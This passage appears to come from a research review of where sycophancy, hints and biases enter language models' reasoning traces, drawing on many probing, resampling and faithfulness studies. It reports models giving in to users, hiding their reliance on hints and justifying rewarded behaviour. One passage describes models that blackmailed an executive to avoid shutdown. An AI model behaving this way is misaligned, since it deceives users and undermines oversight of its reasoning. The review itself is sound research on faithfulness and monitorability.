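Feng and colleagues found that, on questions with a right answer, the most common fault in sycophantic traces was inconsistency. In these cases, the reasoning supports a different answer or none, but the conclusion abruptly switches to the user's answer.

Even so, the paper's categories may undercount cases where the model switches to the user's answer at the end. In one algebra problem, the user suggests 12.5. Qwen2.5-7B solves the equation incorrectly, gets 2, and then chooses the 12.5 option. The paper classes this as a calculation error because annotators labelled the first error, but the model agrees with the user only in the last line.

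In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in five newer models that work with images. The tasks were reading clocks, judging pathology slides, solving problems with diagrams and answering questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A user asserted a wrong answer, either along with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The team kept only questions that the model got right without pressure, and a panel of language models judged the reasoning and the answer separately.

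Only 0.0–0.5% of responses had sound reasoning but ended with the user's mistaken answer. In 11% to 59% of responses, depending on the model and setting, both the reasoning and the answer shifted to agree with the user. Of the responses that ended with the user's answer, at most about 3% had sound reasoning.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, report almost the opposite for text questions. They pressured models over several turns and found that the trace was still correct in about half the cases where the answer flipped. That share fell to 11–15% when they turned the reasoning mode off. The pattern was strong in Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B but weak in Gemma-4-31B-it.

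Differences in models, tasks and amounts of pressure could contribute to this gap, but the definitions probably matter too. Islam and colleagues count reasoning as sycophantic if it makes concessions to the user's claim, while Li, Krishnan and Padman check whether the reasoning stays factually correct. Suppose a trace works out the right answer and ends, "but the user thinks C, so I'll go with C." Islam and colleagues could count this as sycophantic reasoning, while Li, Krishnan and Padman could count it as a correct trace with a wrong answer.

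An experiment by Islam and colleagues shows that models can also give in to a user after reasoning that contains no concession. For questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried, they replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and asked only for the answer. This made 79.2% of answers correct on the diagram problems, but only 31.4% on the pathology questions. The pathology questions are yes-or-no, so in the other cases the model gave the user's answer straight after its own correct reasoning. When the models wrote the reasoning themselves under pressure and gave in, the concession almost always appeared in the reasoning before the answer.

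None of these studies measured both anchors and reversals on the same traces, so it is unclear whether reversals come later. The two could also mark the same change. Rollouts detect when the user's answer becomes likely, which may be well before the model writes anything in its favour, so one trace can contain both an early anchor and an abrupt switch in the last line.

A reversal late in a conversation may come early in a trace. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which Grok-4.1 correctly names skin as the body's largest organ. After the user suggests the liver, the model begins its next reply with the liver as its answer, which it justifies by restricting the question to internal organs. The type of pressure may also matter. Chen and colleagues found that a bare "Are you sure?" works through different attention heads than a stated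 opinion does. The heads involved in "Are you sure?" suppress the model's first answer and promote a revised one, even though the user hasn't named an alternative.

### Larger models and questions without a right answer

Nobody has repeated Duszenko's position measurement on a large model. The nearest evidence is from Islam and colleagues, who sorted the first sign of drift by the kind of sentence it appeared in. On clock questions, drift began with the model's reading of the image in 86–100% of cases. On stereotype questions, it began with a reference to the user's belief in 64–100% of cases. The pathology and diagram questions were mixed. Agreement on these labels was weak (Cohen's kappa of 0.28–0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and no model had more than 17 usable clock questions. The results still suggest that where agreement with the user enters depends on which part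 of the task the model can most easily reinterpret.

Some newer models may rarely adopt a user's wrong answer on problems they can check, which would leave little to locate in their traces. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested two models on puzzles and systems of equations. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude-Sonnet-5 adopted the user's wrong answer in none of 548 conversations, and GPT-5.6-Luna in none of 648. With less reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna solved only 24.4% of the hardest puzzles before any pushback, compared with 98.1% at maximum. The paper concludes that most concessions on hard problems happen because the model has no verified answer of its own and follows the user, the only one who sounds certain. In such cases, it is more useful to intervene where the model fails to solve the problem than at the sentence where it gives in.

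On questions of opinion, more reasoning had no consistent effect. Feng and colleagues found more sycophancy on moral dilemmas than on factual questions. The most common fault was one-sidedness. In one trace, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying writing torture scenes that the story needs, and the user thinks the novelist should stop. Qwen2.5-7B lists five considerations, nearly all against continuing, and agrees with the user. The trace is biased by what the model left out, although no sentence in it is clearly wrong or marks a change of direction.

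These were still choices between two options. Chen and colleagues also tested trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. Eight of the ten early attention heads with the strongest effect were the same as in the multiple-choice test, so the user's opinion seems to enter the model by a similar route in both. These studies did not measure where agreement enters in longer open-ended answers, such as advice or an essay. Rollouts would be harder to use there, because a researcher would first have to decide which of the many possible replies count as agreement.

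## Where hints and other cues take hold

A hint is usually a single line, so it is easier to study than a cue such as a student's worry. A researcher can delete the line and ask the question again to see how the model answers without it.

### The paired-prompt test

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) introduced this kind of test. One version reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always came first. Changes like this could sway a model's answer, and its written reasoning could misrepresent the reason for it.

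Mirtaheri and Belkin ask a model each question once without a hint, then once per answer option with a hint naming that option. Comparing the answers shows whether the model switched to the hinted option (motivated), kept its original answer against the hint (resistant) or would have chosen the hinted option anyway (aligned).

If a model answers B without a hint, a hint naming B can produce only an aligned case, while hints naming A, C or D can produce motivated or resistant ones. About a quarter of the hinted prompts for four-option questions are therefore aligned. One of the four hints names the correct answer, so a motivated answer can be an improvement.

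An unsure model might switch answers just because the prompt changed. In a four-option question, a random switch would land on one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one twice as often as on the hinted one. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that switches to unhinted options are uncommon, so chance probably explains few of the motivated cases.

The experiments used Qwen-3-8B with its thinking mode on and two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA and AQuA (algebra). Gemma, the smallest model, gave motivated answers most often. The models followed hints least often on algebra and much more often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue for several options.

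The most effective hint put an answer in the model's own earlier reply and asked for an explanation. The expert's opinion was less effective, and the tag in the prompt's markup was the least effective.

### Predictions from before the first word

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether the answer would be motivated, using activations from just before the trace began. They excluded traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", except where the hint was an earlier reply.

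The probes reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 65–82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gives 100%.

Part of that score may come from recognising aligned cases. Suppose 30% of hinted prompts are motivated, 25% aligned and 45% resistant. A probe that identifies every aligned case but can't separate motivated cases from resistant ones would have an AUC of (25 + 45/2)/70, or 68%. Such a probe would detect whether the hint matches the model's own preference, but couldn't predict whether the model will give in when they differ.

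Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, changed models' activations to test whether they use such an early signal. They could often read a model's decision to call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction of that decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its trace. The early signal can therefore affect the outcome, but at the low end of that range the behaviour nearly always stayed the same.

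*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) mainly studies instruction-tuned models but includes one reasoning model. Probes had some success predicting that model's final answer in advance, but steering had little success changing it.

### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

These results suggest that the prompt fixes the answer and the trace then justifies it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the hint gives the reasoning a small push at every step, which it calls nudged reasoning.

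Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B MMLU questions with a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They took the hinted prompts from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

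They then cut the trace after each sentence, pasted the text up to that point into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post on the experiment, gives the example of a model that picks the wrong option 10% of the time on its own and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences of a hinted trace. Those sentences have added 20 percentage points.

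The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew longer, without a large jump at any one sentence. This suggests that the hint's effect was spread through the reasoning, since the share would have risen early and then levelled off if the hint had affected only the opening, or stayed low until the last few sentences if it had worked only near the end.

The rise alone isn't evidence that the hint pushed the reasoning toward the hinted answer. Every trace in the sample ended in that answer, so the share had to be high by the end, and it would also rise in a trace that reached the same answer without a hint. The curve could also be gradual if the model chose the answer at the start and then generated arguments for it, because each new argument would make the model that continues the trace more likely to give that answer.

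Two other findings support the idea of repeated pushes more directly. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint seems to make the model less likely to reconsider. The post also reports that the sentences that most increased the share of hinted answers tended to be ones the hint had made more likely. The researchers tested whether weaker error correction could explain the whole effect and found no evidence that it did.

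### Names on a résumé

A cue can also be a fact that nobody intended as a hint. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They used eight prompts on which the model's decision varied, averaging 46% "yes".

The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Statements that the candidate was overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards "no". According to the post, the name affected both how often the model called the candidate too senior and whether it then mentioned the advantages of seniority.

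The largest gap was between names suggesting a Black woman and a white man. In a regression, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of this gap on average, though the link was statistically clear for only five of the eight résumés. This suggests that much of the bias operates through ordinary judgements about the candidate that don't mention gender or ethnicity.

A sentence that does state a motive may have little effect. Macar and colleagues also studied four models that, in a fictional company, blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed a sentence about self-preservation, the model sometimes wrote a similar one later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. This took only about one to four attempts, and removing the idea barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned what to do had a larger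 effect.

### Returning to the hint near the end

The evidence that a model uses the hint again before it answers comes mainly from one example in Mirtaheri and Belkin's paper. They trained probes on Qwen-3-8B's activations at different points in the trace to recover which option the hint had named. On MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell to nearly 0.25 (chance for four options) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end.

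They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But the hint stays in the prompt, so the model can use it at any token. The probe's chance accuracy in the middle of the trace shows only that it couldn't read the option from the activations there.

The middle of a trace is also harder to probe. The first and last positions come at similar points in the reasoning in every trace, while the halfway token might belong to a calculation in one trace and a definition in another. A probe trained on that mixture could do worse even if the hint had the same influence throughout.

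Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the end of the trace even when the model had rejected it, so a strong signal there does not mean that the hint decided the answer. The model may be comparing its own answer with the hint.

The transplants are evidence against a purely late effect, because the earlier sentences already favoured the hinted answer. But they come from a different model, so the hint may still have more of its effect at the end of Qwen-3-8B's reasoning.

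### Is the outcome fixed before the reasoning begins?

Duszenko concludes from probes at the end of the prompt that the prompt does not determine sycophancy. Mirtaheri and Belkin measured something different, so their findings do not necessarily contradict this conclusion, though they seem to.

| | Duszenko | Mirtaheri and Belkin |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Five-turn conversation with a wrong suggestion | One hint, naming each option in turn |
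| Label | Sycophantic anchor, found with rollouts | Motivated answer, found with paired prompts |
| Probe | Linear | Non-linear |
| Choice of next token | Random sampling at temperature 0.6 | Always the likeliest token |
| Result before reasoning | 55–68% balanced accuracy | 65–82% AUC |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on each of two groups. It is usually lower than the same probe's AUC. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, Duszenko's four results correspond to AUCs of about 57%, 68%, 73% and 75%. Three of the four fall within Mirtaheri and Belkin's range.

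Other differences could explain why Duszenko's results are still somewhat lower. Mirtaheri and Belkin used non-linear probes, which did better than linear ones in their comparison, especially before the trace began. Their probes also had far more training data, with 3,200 questions in most sets and a prompt for every option, compared with Duszenko's 509 conversations. Duszenko's prompts also contain no aligned cases to recognise, because the suggestion is always wrong and the model can usually answer the question.

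How the models chose their tokens also affects how well a probe can predict their answers. A model that always picks the most likely token writes the same trace every time it gets the same prompt, so the prompt literally determines the answer. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and no probe can predict all of them.

An accurate prediction wouldn't prove that the model had already decided. For example, a trace might have 41 sentences, each favouring one of two options, with the majority determining the answer. Each sentence has a 50% chance of favouring option B without a hint and a 60% chance with one. The hinted model will answer B about 90% of the time, so an observer who sees only the prompt can predict its answer well, even though no single sentence determines it.

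The same example produces a gradual transplant curve. If 12 of the first 20 sentences favour B and the model continues without the hint, it will answer B about 81% of the time, compared with 50% without those sentences.

This helps to reconcile *Thought Branches* with a result that seems to favour early commitment. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a set of 100 stories about personal conflicts. An online community had largely agreed that each story's author was in the wrong, and a cue suggested the opposite. The researchers sampled 50 rollouts from each step and looked for steps that changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found such a step in 58% of traces without the cue but only 15% of traces with it.

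The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, up from 37% without it. In the example shown, the probability of the final answer was already close to 100% at the first step, so later steps could barely raise it. But the cue stayed in the prompt for every rollout, so it influenced each continuation too. The probability would stay flat whether the model firmly decided on its answer at the start or the cue reliably pushed it toward that answer at every step.

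The type of model also seems to matter. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked models' confidence in their final answers to common-sense, analytical and science questions by asking for an answer after each step. On average, distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's traces, changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

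When a cue changed the answer, the distilled models often became more confident in the cued option as the trace went on, while the reinforcement-trained models were confident in it from the start. *Thought Branches* used a distilled model for its transplants, and three of Duszenko's four models were distilled, which may be one reason both found a more gradual process.

Together, the studies better support the idea that a model leans towards the cued answer early than the idea that it has already decided on it. Some models lean so strongly on some questions that the reasoning rarely changes the answer. When repeated runs of the same hinted prompt end in different answers, something during the trace must still affect the outcome.

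### Where traces mention the hint

A model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that always named a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged that the model's answer depended on the hint. The first column below is calculated from Young's counts.

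| Hint | Answer switched to the hinted option | Trace acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the prompt's markup | 26% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 54% | 79.4% |

Young's weakest hint resembles Mirtaheri and Belkin's strongest. Young only told the model that it had chosen an option in a previous conversation, while Mirtaheri and Belkin put the answer in the model's own reply and asked it to explain. The wording and placement of a hint can therefore matter as much as its type.

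A second method, which first searched the trace for phrases such as "professor said", gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% for professor hints instead of 53.9%. The models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge found that the trace presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer in only about half the cases.

Young based the hints on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Young reports that the study found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. More explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

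A keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

These counts don't show at which step a hint first appears, but one example suggests that a trace can return to a hint many times. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same layers repeatedly. In a medical coding question, the prompt included the user's guess and an instruction to conceal it. In the trace, the model repeatedly compared the guessed code with another, and each time returned to the guess by citing the user or the instruction. The three excerpts contain 9, 10 and 25 sentences that refer to the user, but they were the most extreme of those sampled.

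The point at which a trace mentions a hint may also reveal little about when the hint began to influence the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found similar confidence curves in distilled models whether or not the trace acknowledged the cue.

For agents, it matters where the cue comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. They put this cue, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the trace included a stated decision to tailor the answer.

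All 15 models stated the decision in their traces less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less likely to state the decision when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary.

The cue may not have influenced some of these answers. They matched the preference between 43% and 58% of the time. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match about half of them.

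### Models that ignore the hint

Hints often don't change a model's answer. According to the post on nudged reasoning, a hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions only 4–15% of the time. Young's more explicit hints had more influence, but even the most susceptible model, Qwen3.5-27B, switched to the hinted option in only 44.6% of runs on average. MiniMax-M2.5 switched in 20.2%.

Some newer closed models almost completely resist at least one related pressure, a user's wrong answer. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna never adopted one in the puzzle and equation tests described earlier. The models could check answers to those problems, so the result may not carry over to questions of judgement.

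Studies of where in a reasoning trace a hint takes effect can only use cases where the model followed the hint. If a model rarely follows hints, these may mostly be questions on which its answer was already uncertain. Hints could take effect at a different point on questions the model answers reliably.

### Biases that come from training

Training can also bias a model's reasoning toward a particular conclusion. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used the term "RL-induced motivated reasoning" for traces that justified whatever behaviour reinforcement learning had rewarded. Almost all the justifications for harmful actions appealed to the user's well-being.

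Howe and Carroll tracked this effect throughout training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the other four each rewarded a preference for safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. During testing, they gave each model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated) and found more motivated reasoning as training went on. One of the researchers independently rated 50 traces from one setting and came within a point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them. Models trained to prefer safe options justified not following principles that favoured risk, and models trained to take risks did the same with principles that favoured safety.

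In the four settings about preferences, the main prompt asked the model to state the response it believed was correct before working through the principles. Because the prompt put the conclusion first, we can't tell from these traces where a model would otherwise have introduced it. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily.

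The paired-prompt test can't isolate this kind of bias, because there is no line to delete from the prompt. A researcher can instead give the same prompt to the model from before the training and compare the two traces.

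## When the answer settles and which biases grow late

A bias can change a model's answer only before the model settles on it. Experiments on maths and science questions suggest that models often settle well before the end of their reasoning traces. But when models estimate a quantity or judge a person, their answers can keep shifting in one direction until the last few lines.

### Finding the commitment boundary

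Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the settling point in three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The tasks were competition maths (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond). After each sentence of a trace, the researchers closed the reasoning, opened an answer box and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the first token of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

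i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In the first fence trace, the probability of £224 might be 5% after step 6, 30% after the check in step 7, 90% after step 8 and 98% after step 9. The largest rise is 60 points, at step 8, so that step is the boundary.

Finding the largest rise in confidence is slightly different from finding when the forced answer stops changing. Every trace has a largest rise, even if confidence climbs evenly or collapses later. Two findings suggest that the largest rise usually marks a real change. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and in every trace the team kept, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values. Hidden reasoning after the cut probably had little effect, because an open answer box mostly prevents it.

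The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's, depending on the task. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the boundary's position more than task difficulty does.

They contrast this with *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which Boppana, Ma and colleagues found that difficulty mattered. But that paper measured something else, which it calls performative reasoning. At a given step, it compared how well a monitor could predict the final answer from the text with how well a probe or a forced answer could. Reasoning is performative to the extent that the monitor does worse. A model could settle on its answer late and its reasoning could still be performative, for example if a probe can read the answer 60% of the way through but the monitor can't predict it from the text until 80%.

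Difficulty also has some effect in Scalena and colleagues' data. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when the model first assigned high confidence to a different answer, and 306 when it went straight to its final answer.

### The traces that dropped out

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces on questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5.

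A further filter removed traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. If the final answer is 49 and an earlier candidate is 420, a high probability for the token "4" could indicate either number. The filter removed about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025, leaving 39.

Excluding questions that the model could already answer makes the average boundary later, because on those questions the answer is settled before the reasoning starts. The requirement that reasoning make the correct answer more likely matters more for locating errors. A trace can meet it only if the correct answer ends up with a probability of at least 0.5, so nearly all the remaining traces must end in a right answer. Traces in which the model reasons its way from a right answer to a wrong one are always excluded. The study therefore can't show when models settle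 on wrong answers, or whether a bias can overturn an answer that seemed settled.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers to factual questions first appeared in its reasoning traces. On the SimpleQA benchmark, they first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%.

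Making the traces about 2.7 times as long would produce this whole change even if a wrong answer always appeared after the same number of tokens. After guessing, the model repeated its answer, often with invented details, and went from "maybe" to "fairly sure", which is better evidence that it settled early.

### What the rest of the trace does

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 and forcing a new answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

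| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the numbers after the boundary altered 28% of the answers, so the model does use the later text when it answers, even though they call that text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. A fairer comparison would keep the rest of the trace when changing numbers before the boundary. They deleted everything after the boundary in that case, so the model had no later restatement of the correct numbers to use, whereas it still had all the earlier working when they changed the later numbers.

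The team also trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise the boundary, and stopped the reasoning where the probe found it. On GPQA Diamond, this saved 35% of the tokens with a small loss of accuracy. On the logic puzzles, it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the probe stopped the reasoning too soon.

The wording of a trace doesn't reveal the boundary. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before it.

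### Settling without the filters

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length and read the probabilities of the answer letters at each cut. They didn't limit their sample to traces in which reasoning helped. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten.

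On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the steepest gains in the last 40% of the trace. This conflicts less than it seems with a boundary near the middle, because the boundary in gpt-oss-20b, which both teams tested, comes as late as 68% of the way through the trace on one task. The average is also smooth, like the one Feng and colleagues found, and could hide sudden jumps in individual traces. Inserting part of a trace from another question gave little or no gain, so the improvement comes from the trace's question-specific content rather than its length.

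Answers went from right to wrong over the trace on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Ballon and colleagues suggest that long reasoning occasionally leads models astray. Lucky guesses could explain most of the GPQA figure. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the models ended up wrong on 27–51% of questions, so guessing alone would produce right-to-wrong changes on 7–13% of all questions. For MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same calculation gives 2–4%, slightly below the observed figure. If so, few traces overturned an answer the model knew.

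A settled answer can also be wrong. Confidence rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and wrong reasoning became harder to correct later in the trace. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had another, usually stronger, model continue them. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer 43–68% of the time when given the first fifth of a trace, but only 26–50% when given the first four fifths. Harder questions may account for part of this decline, since the first model has already corrected itself on many of the easier ones by the four-fifths point.

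### First guesses and extra checking

A model can favor an answer before it writes anything. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer each question 64 times without reasoning. On AIME 2024, the most common guess was right for at most 3.3% of problems, while accuracy after reasoning was 63–77%, so the models' final answers clearly often differed from these guesses.

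A model's immediate guess seems to affect how long it keeps checking. On three tasks, traces were 21–43% longer in the half of cases where the guess was furthest from the final answer. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess was about 20. It worked out the correct answer, 211, and then used many more tokens reconsidering it.

To test whether the guess causes the extra checking, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt once the 14B model had reached its first answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31–53% and barely changed accuracy. They conclude that rereading the question revives the guess, but the model may also have stopped sooner because it could no longer check its work against the question. In a more direct experiment, they trained guesses into the model and found that wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning while accurate ones shortened it.

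Extra checking can make an answer seem to settle earlier in a trace. When the 14B model counted letters in words, it wrote its first answer after about 250 tokens, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. That was 48% of the way through the English traces but only 23% of the way through the Chinese ones, which were twice as long. Gemma's early boundary might likewise reflect long rechecking more than fast settling.

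### Estimates that move to the favoured side

A model that rechecks surprising results but accepts expected ones favours the answer it expected. It can favour an answer it prefers on moral grounds in the same way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task called the Donation Bet. The user asks for an accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other.

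The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on each side about half the time. The researchers ran every question with the good cause on each side and calculated:

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means 90% of their answers were on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

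In one example, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's trace, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, alongside repeated assurances that it is honest. The estimate fell mainly because the model lowered the number of spots per giraffe from 450 to 300. Each of those numbers is plausible, and the multiplications are correct.

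Betley and colleagues used a language model to extract the successive estimates from each trace. The table shows the median first and last estimates of Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort, relative to the threshold.

| Good side | First estimate | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8% above | 12% above |
| Below the threshold | At the threshold | 12% below |

The medians for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't move apart like this. But for every model, the last estimate was on the good side more often than the first. For some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final answer was often more biased than the last estimate in the trace. For closed models, the team mostly had summaries of the traces, which may have left out a final revision.

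Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side in 92% of cases when its first estimate was on that side, and in 48% when its first estimate was on the bad side. It was therefore six times as likely to cross from bad to good as from good to bad (48% against 8%). If the model were simply anchored to its first estimate, it should cross equally often in both directions. Distance from the boundary may explain some of the difference, because the model's shorter traces usually started far on the good side.

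### Why biased stopping leaves no faulty step

A model can produce biased answers from honest estimates just by choosing when to stop. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of a threshold, regardless of the earlier ones. The model keeps estimating until it gets one on the favorable side or has made three, then reports the last.

| Estimates in the trace | Probability | Final answer |
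|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | Good side |
| Bad, good | 25% | Good side |
| Bad, bad, good | 12.5% | Good side |
| Bad, bad, bad | 12.5% | Bad side |

The model ends on the good side 87.5% of the time, a bias of 0.75, which is close to the highest that Betley and colleagues measured. Yet a reviewer could examine every estimate and find nothing wrong. The bias arises because the model rechecks unwelcome results but not welcome ones, as with the model that stops its fence trace at £216.

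Rollouts would point to the wrong place. In a trace whose three estimates come out bad, bad, and good, the chance of ending on the good side starts at 87.5%, falls to 75% and then 50%, and jumps to 100% at the last estimate. That estimate would look like the turning point, although it was made as honestly as the other two.

The example also helps to explain why longer traces were less biased in most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested. In the example, traces with one or two estimates always end on the good side, while those with three do so only half the time. This is because the model reasons for longer more often when the first results are unwelcome, not because the extra reasoning makes it fairer. Most of the real models also wrote longer traces when their first estimate was on the bad side. But this can't explain everything, because raising the reasoning effort in advance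 also reduced the bias of Claude models.

Real models don't follow such a simple rule. If they did, every trace with two or more estimates would start on the bad side. The researchers' trajectories include only such traces, yet Claude Opus 4.7's median first estimate was on the good side in one version of the bet and at the threshold in the other. The model must therefore also lean towards the good side from the start, or keep revising after it gets there. Comparing the two versions of the bet shows the overall bias without separating these causes.

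### Favouring an option for its place in the list

Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, such as favouring option A. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that a given reasoning model shows more position bias on questions where its trace is longer. Hard questions tend to produce longer traces, so this could simply mean that models default to a particular position when they are uncertain.

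The paper also restarted traces from different points, and the share of continuations that shifted to the model's preferred position rose from 16% for early restarts to 32% for late ones. This is the most direct evidence that a bias unrelated to a question's content can grow during a trace. But if "late" means after a certain number of tokens, only long traces have late points, so hard questions would again be overrepresented among late restarts. Restarting the same traces at every point would avoid this.

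Comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without reasoning also avoids the problem, but it can't show where in the trace the bias arises. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for four small models. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, estimated position bias increased in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

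Some late position bias may come from formatting. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. In 27% of its traces, the model wrote its answer in a box, which made the forced answer more likely to be A.

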